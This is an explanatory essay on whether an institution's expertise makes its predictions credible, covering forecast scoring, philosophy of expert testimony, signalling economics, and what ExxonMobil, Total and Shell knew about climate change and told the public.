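# Does an institution's expertise make its predictions credible? The case of oil companies and climate change

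## What it means to judge a prediction by the institution behind it

ExxonMobil, the American oil company formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, has both projected global warming and publicly dismissed such projections, with the same institutional expertise in both cases. Between 1977 and 2003, its scientists reported sixteen projections of warming from fossil fuel emissions, some in internal memos and some in scientific journals. The average was about 0.2 °C per decade. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the projections with later temperatures and found that most were accurate. Yet Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that projections of the future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models". His successor, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders in 2013 that "our ability to project the future with any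 degree of certainty" was very limited (Breaking Energy, 2013).

### Two opposite inferences

People take opposite lessons from this. One is "they had the experts, so believe them". In testimony to the US Senate Budget Committee, Geoffrey Supran, the lead author of the 2023 study, argued from the accuracy of the projections that Exxon knew what burning its products would do. That is a claim about the past, but it generalises easily. If an oil company's scientists saw the warming coming, then institutions full of experts can foresee what they cause, and outsiders should listen when such an institution makes a prediction. Written out, the argument seems to be this:

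1. The institution employs people who understand the subject.
2. People who understand a subject predict it well.
3. What the institution tells the public is what those people predict.
4. Therefore the public should believe the institution's predictions.

Premise 1 is usually easy to establish, and it is the one people argue for, but whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about forecasting, and it doesn't follow from the concept of understanding. Premise 3 was false of Exxon on climate change, and anyone who reasoned this way in 1999 would have believed Raymond.

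An institution's stake in a prediction is a good reason to disbelieve it only if the stake changes the prediction, and by enough that a listener does better to ignore it. A listener who knows only that the stake exists cannot even tell which way to correct the prediction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares two industries. American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and chose to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, whereas today's AI companies, in Kayser-Bril's view, protect themselves by talking up future dangers. If both readings are right, a commercial interest can lead one firm to play a risk down and another to play it up.

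A rule of rejecting every claim from an interested source would have ruled out Exxon's climate projections, which were good even though oil money paid for them. It would also count against the 2023 study of those projections, since Supran and a co-author, Naomi Oreskes, have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment from them. That is a poor reason to dismiss the study, because Supran and colleagues used documents in public archives and published their method, so a sceptic can redo the calculations. A prediction can't be checked against the outcome until the period it covers arrives. Until then, people can judge it only by its reasoning, if anyone has published it, and by what they can infer from the nature of the institution.

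### Four things that pass for expertise

The word "expertise" runs together at least four things, and a person can have any one of them without the rest.

Access to information means having data, research or documents that others lack or get later. A clerk who photocopies a company's accounts a week before publication has access to information, but may be unable to read a balance sheet or predict the share price, and has probably signed a promise to say nothing. Technical knowledge is an understanding of how a system works, such as how carbon dioxide warms the air. A mechanic can explain exactly how a gearbox wears out but, without having seen a particular car's service history, be unable to predict the month it will break down. The mechanic may also exaggerate the wear to sell a repair.

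Forecasting skill is the ability to make predictions that are repeatedly more accurate than a simple baseline, and not by luck. Some bookmakers have this skill for football, though they work from published results, with no inside news from the teams and no more than a fan's grasp of tactics. Candour is saying in public what one believes in private. The bookmakers' odds lack it because they include a profit margin, so they differ slightly from what the bookmakers believe. A friend who sincerely says that a certain horse will win has candour but may know nothing about horses.

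Much of the dispute over what Exxon "knew" is about what the word means. A reader commenting on Bradley's *'ExxonKnew'*, a rebuttal of the company's critics, contrasted two cases. Someone holding an advance copy of an earnings report knows what it says. Someone who predicted in 1927 that the stock market would crash in 1929 only believed it, and the crash did not turn that belief into knowledge. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out technical knowledge. A person with a sound account of why the crash must come is in a better position than a lucky guesser, though in a worse one than the reader of the report. Exxon's scientists had more than a hunch, because they had a physical theory and models built on it.

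Candour is also harder to judge when the speaker is an institution, because it is not obvious whose private belief the public statement should match. Glen Lyons, who worked at Exxon for more than 36 years and whom Bradley quotes, objects that "Exxon doesn't 'know' anything. It's a collection of people", and adds that managers did not always agree with what their staff presented. In Fortune (2023), company spokesman Todd Spitler responded to the 2023 study by pointing to more than 150 papers from four decades of climate research. Both remarks are compatible with the critics' case, since a firm's scientists can be candid in journals while its chief executive, whom most people hear, is not candid with shareholders. But if Lyons is right, "the institution predicted it" is shorthand, and a careful listener has to ask which people made the prediction and whether the speaker shares their view.

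Forecasters discuss candour under the name "consistency". Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, defines consistency as the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Murphy distinguishes it from quality, the match between the forecast and what happened, and from value, the forecast's usefulness to people making decisions. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, remark that consistency is the only one of the three wholly under the forecaster's control, and that others find it hard to verify. They did not assess it in their own study of temperature forecasts because they had no access to what the forecasters privately thought. Outsiders rarely have that access. The Exxon case is unusual because internal documents became public, so historians could compare the private judgements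 with the public ones.

### Forecasts, projections and baselines

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, ideally with a probability attached, while a projection is a statement of what would happen if certain inputs took a given path. "At £300 a month you will clear the loan in four years" is a projection, and the lender's arithmetic can be right even if the borrower stops paying in the second month. "You will clear the loan in four years" is a forecast, because it includes a judgement about what the borrower will pay.

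Climate scientists make the same distinction between projections and forecasts. In *Climate projection*, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes a projection as a simulated response to a scenario of emissions or concentrations, and notes that the scenario depends on social and technological developments that may never happen. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

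A projection of warming can be wrong because the physics was mistaken or because people burned more or less fuel than the scenario assumed, and the difference matters for assigning blame and credit. Supran and colleagues therefore scored each projection by both warming per decade and warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Warming per decade tests the physics and the guess about emissions together. The comparison with forcing comes much closer to testing technical knowledge alone.

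A baseline is the simple prediction that a forecast must beat. (The IPCC uses the word differently, for the state of the world from which one measures change.) The most common baseline is "no change", and another is the long-run average. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, explains that a baseline is necessary because some weather is easy to forecast, so accuracy alone does not show that a forecaster is good. In the Sahara, for example, someone who predicts no rain every day will usually be right.

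### Scoring

The skill score measures how much a prediction improves on a baseline. It is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's error to the baseline's error, so 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than the baseline, and anything below 0% is worse. Brooks and Doswell collected 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. The human forecasters missed by 2.80 °F on average, while the baseline, which predicted the same high as the day before, missed by 6.62 °F.

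2.80 ÷ 6.62 = 0.42
1 − 0.42 = 0.58, a skill score of 58%

Brooks and Doswell also compared the human forecasts with a more accurate baseline, the average of two computer-based forecasts, which missed by 3.04 °F. Against that baseline, the same human forecasts have a skill score of about 8%. Both scores are correct, but a skill score means little without knowing the baseline, and an institution that picks its own can make its forecasts look more skilful by picking a weak one.

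When a forecast is a probability, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of two days and it rains only on the first, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.64, so the score is 0.34.

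First day: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Second day: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.
Brier score: (0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.34

Saying 50% both times would have earned 0.25, so here the confident forecaster did worse than a shrug.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. The modern version halves his original scale, which ran from 0 to 2. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the stated forecast, and it is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 100% expects a score of 0.30, compared with a better 0.21 for saying 70%. The score therefore gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about it, and chief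 executives are not paid according to their Brier scores.

A raw Brier score can make forecasts look better than they are. Slides on verification from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, include a set of forecasts with a score of 0.085, which looks close to perfect. The baseline for the same events scored 0.094, so the improvement was under 10%. The problem is worst for rare events. If something happens one time in a hundred, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.01 without knowing anything. So it makes no sense to compare the Brier scores of institutions that forecast different things.

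Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 75% chance, about three quarters of them happen. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa gives an example with 64 predictions. Of the 12 events given a 75% chance, 9 happened, exactly the predicted share, but 2 of the 8 events given a 0% chance also happened, when none should have. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

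None of these measures is much use for judging a single prediction. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the 70% may still have been right. A listener needs a track record of the forecaster's past predictions, including the misses, scored against what happened. The man who predicted the 1929 crash would need a few dozen more predictions on record before investors should rely on him. The predictions should also be reasonably independent, since ten forecasts of one election amount to about one test. An institution's record is harder to use because its staff change, and the people who earned the record may have retired before the prediction in question was made.

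### What different kinds of evidence can test

Philosophers and economists have asked when a layperson has good reason to trust an expert who has something to gain. Their arguments can be used to assess whether the two inferences would hold even if their factual premises were true. Company archives provide evidence about access, technical knowledge and candour, because they let us compare what a firm said privately with what it said publicly. They can establish forecasting skill only once someone checks their projections against what happened, and then only on one subject. A firm could predict warming well and everything else badly, and the obvious way to check is to look at how accurate oil companies' past forecasts of prices, demand and technology were.

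To find out how much private information helps, researchers can compare institutions that hold it with outsiders who forecast the same quantities without it. Forecasting tournaments, which put the same questions to many people and score the answers, allow a similar test of technical knowledge by comparing professional experts in a subject with superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Comparing industry-funded forecasts with independent ones, from academics or public statistical bodies with nothing to gain, comes closest to measuring how a stake in the outcome affects predictions, provided that both groups were predicting the same thing at the same time.

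## Arguments from philosophy and economics about trusting expert institutions

Philosophers writing about expertise usually ask how a layperson can tell who understands a subject, while economists writing about information usually ask what someone who understands it will choose to tell others. Anyone who argues that an institution deserves belief because it is full of experts needs a good answer to both questions.

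### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and lacks the training to settle the matter. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A person can have a reputation as an expert without either. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use to choose between the two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

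Arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because the novice can't check most of the premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice can still infer that the first knows more. But this inference is weak, since a well-coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. If a novice starts out 50% confident in the claim, the expert's endorsement should raise that to 80%. A second expert of the same quality, who studied the question separately, should raise it to 94%. But if the second expert would have copied the first whether or not the claim was true, the novice's confidence should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more experts did the same. Goldman's own example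 of such copying is a guru with slavish followers.

Alvin Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but someone who can't judge the subject seems unable to judge the expert's past answers either. He resolves this by pointing out that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Predictions are therefore among the expert claims that laypeople are best placed to check, provided they can wait. Jurors can't wait, and they have no chance to look up an expert witness's record during a trial.

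### What an institution's name supplies

An institution's name is evidence that others have assessed its staff, because employers test the people they hire and universities have already examined them. These assessments mostly cover technical knowledge. Few employers ask a chemist for a record of how accurate their past forecasts were, and fewer still hire one for frankness with the public. A listener can also infer something from the name about the institution's access to information, since an oil company has drilling data that outsiders lack. The listener can usually infer the institution's interests too.

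People can easily mistake the size of a company's scientific staff for agreement among experts. When a spokesman speaks for a company with a thousand scientists, the public hears only one view. He would have repeated that view whether or not it was true, just as a guru's follower repeats whatever the guru says. The scientists' separate opinions might be strong evidence, but the public doesn't hear them separately.

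Knowing which institution made a prediction doesn't tell us the arguments for it, and it tells us about a track record only if someone has scored the institution's past predictions. The people who earned that record may also have retired. Goldman partly answers this worry by arguing that if they trained their successors, the successors plausibly have comparable knowledge and methods. How plausible this is depends on the training, and the argument would not apply to a company that replaced its forecasting team with outside consultants.

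He also worries about biases that affect a whole field. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their evidence, and a novice will struggle to notice because the colleagues who would normally correct them share the habit. An institution's internal review is open to the same doubt when all the reviewers depend on the same budget.

### Relying on people one cannot check

Laypeople can still reasonably rely on experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and that he has countless other beliefs like it. He argues that such a belief can be rational if he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

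Experts depend on other people's knowledge too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had together spent perhaps 50 working years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. He suggests that in such cases the group may know the result even though no single member does. This is a good reply to the former Exxon employee's remark that the company can't know anything because it is a collection of people, since the team of physicists was also a collection of people.

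The physicists' result was trustworthy, however, because each of them honestly reported what he or she had found. Hardwig argues that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In a company, the chain runs from the public through a spokesman and several managers to a scientist, and any of these employees can break it. Anyone who listened to Lee Raymond in 1999 had good reasons to believe that Exxon employed people with good reasons for their views on climate, but those people's reasons did not support what Raymond was saying.

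Deference has another limit, which matters more for predictions than for physics. Hardwig holds that experts are less likely than laypeople to be mistaken where sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. Decades of inquiry have been effective in explaining how carbon dioxide warms the air, but it isn't obvious that they have been effective in predicting the price of oil ten years ahead. If they haven't, Hardwig's argument gives no reason to defer to an oil company's price forecasts. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes much further and denies that expert judgements under uncertainty are significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. On this view, experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. Mizrahi's claim seems too strong if applied to all expertise, since astronomers predict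 eclipses accurately. Whether it is true of forecasting can be tested, and the answer may well differ from one subject to another.

### When it is fair to judge a claim by its source

Logic textbooks long treated the appeal to authority as a fallacy, and "he would say that, wouldn't he" as another. Walton, who studied both kinds of argument, thought that appeals to expert opinion are often reasonable but always provisional. In Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, the basic form is that a source is an expert in a subject, that the source asserts something within it, and that the assertion is therefore acceptable until someone gives a reason to doubt it. He supplies six questions with which to look for such a reason. Put to an institution, they run roughly as follows:

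1. How much expertise does the institution really have?
2. Does that expertise cover the subject of this claim?
3. What exactly did its experts assert, and does the claim follow from it?
4. Is the source personally reliable?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence do the experts have?

Exxon's public position in 1999 did badly on questions 3 and 5. Exxon's own projections showed warming, as did those of most climate scientists elsewhere. A listener who asked only question 1 would have found nothing wrong with the position.

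A financial stake in a claim can take away a reason to believe it without showing that it is false. A distinction that Walton takes from the philosopher John Pollock explains this. If a ball looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, but doesn't show that the ball is another colour. Similarly, if a company profits from saying that its product is safe, and would say so whether or not it was true, its saying so gives little reason to believe it. But it would be a fallacy to conclude from the company's profit that the product is dangerous.

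It also matters whether the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Hardwig observes that attacks on an expert's motives are "not always fallacious", and that they count for more when a layperson makes them than when a fellow expert does, because the fellow expert can test the argument and find any bias. A climate scientist who dismissed Exxon's published models because of who paid for them would therefore be making a mistake that a shareholder with no physics would not. The scientist should still consider who paid, because the company may have left several other papers unpublished, and a careful reading of a faultless published paper would not reveal that.

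People rarely dispute that a company has a stake. Walton's questions leave open how much that stake changes what the company tells the public, a problem economists have studied.

### What an interested speaker can credibly say

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a case where the sender knows something the receiver needs in order to act, but the two want somewhat different actions.

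Suppose that the damage from a product lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that only the firm knows the true figure. A regulator wants to set a tax equal to the damage, but the firm wants the tax to be 10 lower. If the regulator believed the firm's figure, the firm would always report 10 less than the truth. The regulator would start adding 10, the firm would then subtract 20, and before long the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

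A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the firm can say only "below 70" or "above 70". The regulator's best guess is 35 if it hears "below 70" and 85 if it hears "above 70", so it sets the tax at that guess. A firm whose true damage is exactly 70 would like a tax of 60, which is 25 points from each, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. Firms with less damage prefer the tax of 35, and those with more prefer 85. No firm has a reason to lie, so the regulator learns whether the damage is above or below 70.

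If the firm wanted a tax 25 or more points below the damage, even these two messages would stop being credible, and nothing the firm could say would help the regulator. Sobel and Crawford prove that an informed sender always ends up reporting, in effect, only the band in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, provided they settle on the most informative arrangement open to them. The firm in this example knows the damage perfectly, but whether the regulator can use any of that knowledge depends on how far apart their aims are.

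Claims are more credible when the listener can detect a lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who may hide any fact about a product but can't misstate one, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Suppose each product has a test score from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product scored 10 will show the result. Buyers then know that a silent salesman has 9 at most, so a salesman with a 9 does better to show it too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score. In the end only a salesman with a 1 has no reason to disclose, and buyers can infer his score from his silence. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

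This works only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The public usually can't tell that about a research institution. If outsiders don't know which studies a company has run, its silence may mean only that it never studied the question, so a company with bad results looks the same as one with no results. Rules that make drug companies register clinical trials before they begin help because a company that has registered a trial can't claim it never studied the question.

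Milgrom's result is even harder to apply to predictions, because a forecast about 2050 cannot be verified when it is made. A forecast without supporting evidence is therefore close to cheap talk, but published data and models are not, since other experts can check them immediately.

### Statements against interest

People are far more likely to tell lies that help them than lies that hurt them, and American evidence law reflects this. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

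In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had admitted his part and told investigators that the drugs belonged to somebody else. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not whatever else the speaker says alongside them. The parts of an institution's warning often need to be judged separately in the same way. If a manufacturer says that its product could do great damage in careless hands, and that only experienced firms should therefore be licensed to make it, the admission of danger may be against its interest, but the licensing proposal is not.

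Similarly, internal documents such as Exxon's climate memos are credible because their writers were not trying to influence the public. The documents may still be unreliable, since employees also have reasons to please their managers.

### A worked example

Probabilities make it possible to see how much the speaker's policy matters. Suppose that half of all products of a certain kind are harmful, and that a firm tests each product privately and gets the right answer 90% of the time. When the firm finds harm, it publishes the finding only one time in five. Otherwise it says "safe". Out of 1,000 such products, the results are:

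| Public statement | Harmful products (500) | Safe products (500) | Chance of harm, given the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| "Safe" | 410 | 490 | 46% |

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 products, half of them harmful. It privately finds harm in 450 of the harmful products and, wrongly, in 50 of the safe ones. It publishes 90 of the correct findings and 10 of the wrong ones, and calls the other 900 products safe. Its public warnings are therefore right 90% of the time, as often as its private findings of harm. But 410 of the 900 products it calls safe are harmful, so a public "safe" lowers the chance of harm only from 50% to about 46%. If the firm had the same expertise but always reported honestly, "safe" would have lowered the chance to 10%.

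More expertise would hardly make the firm's reassurances more credible. If its test were right 99% of the time and its reporting stayed the same, a report of "safe" would still leave a 45% chance of harm. The same report from an honest firm whose tests were right only 60% of the time would leave a 40% chance, so its reassurance would be more reliable.

The same result would follow if the firm published every finding but designed its tests so that they seldom detected harm. Listeners can't always tell whether a firm is withholding findings or running tests like these, but this calculation doesn't require them to know which.

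A warning from the selective firm is a statement against interest, and it is credible because a firm with that policy warns only when it has found harm. But this shows only that the firm believes the warning. If its private tests were right 60% of the time, its warnings would be right 60% of the time, however much they cost the firm. This is a particular problem for predictions, because the accuracy of an institution's forecasters may be unknown even to the institution.

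### When a warning pays

A warning often doesn't hurt the firm that issues it, though the argument so far has assumed that it always does. A laboratory that finds a danger may receive money to study it. A large manufacturer may welcome safety rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of future dangers protects the AI companies that engage in it.

If the selective firm also issued a warning in one out of every ten cases where its tests found no harm, it would warn about 95 harmful products and 55 safe ones. A warning would then raise the chance of harm to 63% instead of 90%, and a "safe" verdict would leave it at 48%. Even this fairly low rate of opportunistic warnings makes warnings much less informative, because honest ones were already rare. If the firm warned one time in five regardless of what it found, its warnings would carry no information.

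The public can seldom observe such rates, but a listener can ask what the institution would have said if its experts had found the opposite. If a firm stood to lose money by warning of a danger and nothing obliged it to speak, the warning probably reflects a real finding. If the firm is also using the danger to raise funds, the listener should look for some part of the message that the fundraising doesn't explain, such as a costly decision to withdraw a product. This isn't proof, because even a costly act can be an investment. An institution that profits from alarm is more believable when it says a danger is smaller than people think.

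### The case against ignoring institutions altogether

Despite these difficulties, a layperson who disregards every claim from an interested institution gives up useful information. In the original example, someone who takes the selective firm at its word, treating "harmful" as harmful and "safe" as safe, is right about 580 products in 1,000, while someone who ignores the firm and guesses is right about 500. The difference isn't large, but this firm hides four out of five of its bad results, and most of the alternatives to it are better. Taking the firm at its word also means accepting 410 harmful products as safe, so a listener who stands to lose a lot from a harmful product should act on the warnings and largely ignore the reassurances.

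When an institution has no track record, listeners may have little besides its expertise to go on. Hardwig argues that a layperson who mistakenly consults a lesser expert is still better off than one who trusts his or her own opinion. That depends on whether inquiry improves judgment on the subject, and whether the expert is candid enough for his or her statements to reflect that inquiry. Where both conditions hold even partly, the institution's claim is a reasonable starting estimate, which the listener can revise when independent experts report or when the first predictions can be checked against outcomes.

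A company's reassurance should make people more worried if the company usually says nothing about its products and issues reassurances mainly when it has found a problem and fears that others will find it too. Reassurances are then more common when there is harm than when there isn't.

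## What oil companies knew about climate, and where the knowledge came from

In the 1990s, people could have better judged an oil company's reassurances about climate change if they had known what its scientists believed and whether they had learned it from private data. Historians and journalists have since used company files to answer much of this. The files show that the companies' scientists took warming seriously and that most of the science they relied on came from universities and governments.

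### Warnings to the trade association

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, heard about global warming from outsiders well before any oil company studied it. In 1959 it marked the industry's hundredth year with a symposium at Columbia University, where the physicist Edward Teller told the audience that a 10% rise in carbon dioxide would melt the ice caps and flood New York. Teller was right that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he greatly overestimated the effect of a 10% rise. The concentration has risen by more than a third since then, and New York has not been submerged. An oil executive who believed Teller's figure would have been mistaken, though campaigners sometimes treat the talk as the moment the industry "knew".

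In 1965 President Johnson's scientific advisers published a report on pollution. They expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to rise by close to 25% by 2000, which might cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate". Within days, Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), described these findings at its annual meeting.

The API then paid for its own review, which Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation, delivered in 1968. They surveyed published research on gases in the air and concluded that significant temperature changes were "almost certain to occur by the year 2000". Their account of carbon dioxide was a competent summary of other people's work, including the 1965 report, but people often cite the review as the industry's private knowledge because the industry commissioned it.

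### Total's magazine article

The French oil company Total published a warning about global warming in its own magazine in 1971, according to *Early warnings and emerging accountability* (Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta, 2021), which draws on the company's partly open archives and interviews with former staff. The article explained that burning coal and oil was raising the level of carbon dioxide in the air, and that the air might warm as a result, by a calculated 1 to 1.5 °C. It said the polar ice might partly melt, with consequences that were "easy to imagine". It also predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million around 2010, a level it reached in 2015.

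The writer, François Durand-Dastès, was an academic who specialised in the Indian monsoon. When the historians interviewed him in 2020, he remembered working from scientific journals and the report of a 1971 meeting of climate specialists in Stockholm. He said a warming of 1 to 1.5 °C was "more or less common in all scientific journals". Total printed about 6,000 copies of the magazine, and anyone could read it at the French National Library.

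It is harder to tell what Total's managers thought of it. The chief executive signed a foreword to the issue, but he may not have read page 18. In the same year, the French oil industry's business council published a booklet that accepted a slight warming by the end of the century but called the human influence on climate "very controversial" because dust and cloud might offset the warming. From 1972 to 1988, the magazines of Total and of Elf, the other large French oil company, never mentioned climate change. Bonneuil and colleagues leave open whether the executives discussed it privately in the 1970s.

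### Exxon's research

Unlike the API and Total, Exxon went on to do climate science itself. Like them, it began with a summary of other people's results. In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at the company, briefed its management committee on the greenhouse effect, and wrote up the talk the following year. Black told the committee that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for humans to change the climate, and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 2 to 3 °C. He also dwelt on the shortcomings of the climate models before showing their results.

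An internal Exxon study in 1979 also began with "the most widely held theory", under which the trend in fuel use at the time would cause dramatic environmental effects before 2050. The study described the models as very uncertain, because scientists poorly understood how carbon dioxide moves between air, land and sea.

Exxon then tried to reduce that uncertainty. From 1979 to 1982 it ran instruments aboard a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the surface water between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. It wanted to find out how much of the gas the oceans absorb, which affects how fast it builds up in the air. Few universities could have sent a ship along that route so regularly, so this is probably the best example of a company getting climate data that others lacked because it was in the oil business. Oceanographers from Columbia University were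 partners in the project, however. The measurements also tracked only where the gas went, so they could not be used to estimate how much warming a given amount of it would cause.

Exxon used computer models to project global warming. It hired physicists and mathematicians, who worked with Martin Hoffert of New York University. They used energy balance models, which track the heat entering and leaving the Earth without simulating the weather in detail. Of the sixteen projections that Supran and colleagues later scored, twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with independent researchers. The other four came from outside Exxon, and its scientists discussed them in internal reports.

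The best-known of the internal documents is a briefing on the greenhouse effect that Exxon's research company circulated widely among managers in November 1982. It included a graph of future warming from Exxon's own modelling. The covering letter told staff not to distribute the briefing outside the company, though they could draw on it in discussions with outsiders. Exxon's best estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.1 °C of warming. At a company conference in 1984, the Exxon scientist Henry Shaw compared this with the range from leading research institutions, which was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The midpoint of Exxon's range was 2.2 °C, compared with 3.0 °C for the institutions, so Exxon's confidential estimate was, if anything, lower.

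There is little sign that Exxon's scientists slanted their findings to please their employer. In the early 1980s several climatologists calculated that the warming would be much smaller than most of their colleagues thought. An oil company might have welcomed that result, but Exxon's scientists rejected the calculations in internal documents and in journals. In 1982 one of them told a colleague that the company's results were "in accord with the scientific consensus" and subject to the same uncertainties.

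### How the rest of the industry learned

Other companies learned from academics or from Exxon. In 1980 the API's task force on carbon dioxide invited John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, who told the oil companies' representatives that if fuel use kept growing, warming might reach 2.5 °C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5 °C by 2067, with catastrophic ones. Bernard Tramier, then Elf's environmental director, told Bonneuil and colleagues that he was first really alerted at an industry meeting in Houston in 1984. He recalled that Exxon's staff, who had been "very discreet about their own research", now shared their concerns with the other companies. He was speaking 36 years later, so the date may be unreliable, but in 1986 he reported to Elf's executive committee that all models predicted warming, that its size was undetermined, and that the industry would have to prepare to defend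 itself.

Shell employees compiled the confidential 1988 report *The Greenhouse Effect* mainly from published research. The Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers made it public thirty years later. The employees warned that by the time warming became detectable, "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures". They also calculated that Shell's products had accounted for about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1984, which outsiders could have worked out only roughly. Shell's managers could see from this figure how much the company had contributed to the problem, but it didn't help them predict how much the Earth would warm.

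### How much of this was secret

The substance of these briefings was available in public reports. The US government published the 1965 report. In 1967 scientists using an early climate model estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2 °C. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under Jule Charney of MIT reviewed the evidence in 1979 and estimated about 3 °C. Le Monde covered the World Climate Conference that year. Most papers on the subject between 1965 and 1979 predicted warming. A minority predicted cooling, which popular magazines gave more attention than it deserved.

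Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Illinois who worked with Exxon-funded researchers in the 1980s, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the company's knowledge did not surprise him, because people who studied the question knew the same things. Exxon has similarly said in its defence that its researchers "mirrored global understanding". Supran and Oreskes (2017), though highly critical of the company in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, concluded that this defence was accurate for its internal documents and scientific publications. TotalEnergies, formerly Total, also told historians who had studied the company that its knowledge had been no different from what the journals were publishing.

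The companies had technical knowledge but very little information that outside experts lacked. They knew more than their customers, few of whom read National Academy reports or had a scientist to explain them, but so did any university with a good physics department. Exxon's record is therefore weak evidence that companies can foresee things that outside experts can't. If anything, information flowed mostly from outside scientists to the companies. In the early 1990s Elf placed young engineers in climate laboratories in Germany and the United States because its representative in the climate negotiations wanted to know what the scientists were finding.

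A company can mislead people about widely available information, so whether it was candid doesn't depend on whether it had secrets.

### What the public heard

Supran and Oreskes tested Exxon's candour by comparing 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in The New York Times in the style of opinion pieces). One researcher read each document and classified its position on whether global warming was real and caused by humans. To check these classifications, both researchers independently classified 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on about nine in ten.

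Many documents took no position. The table covers those that did.

| Kind of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt, as did 17% of the other publications and one of the 47 peer-reviewed ones. The peer-reviewed count leaves out two publications whose doubts the researchers considered reasonable at the time.

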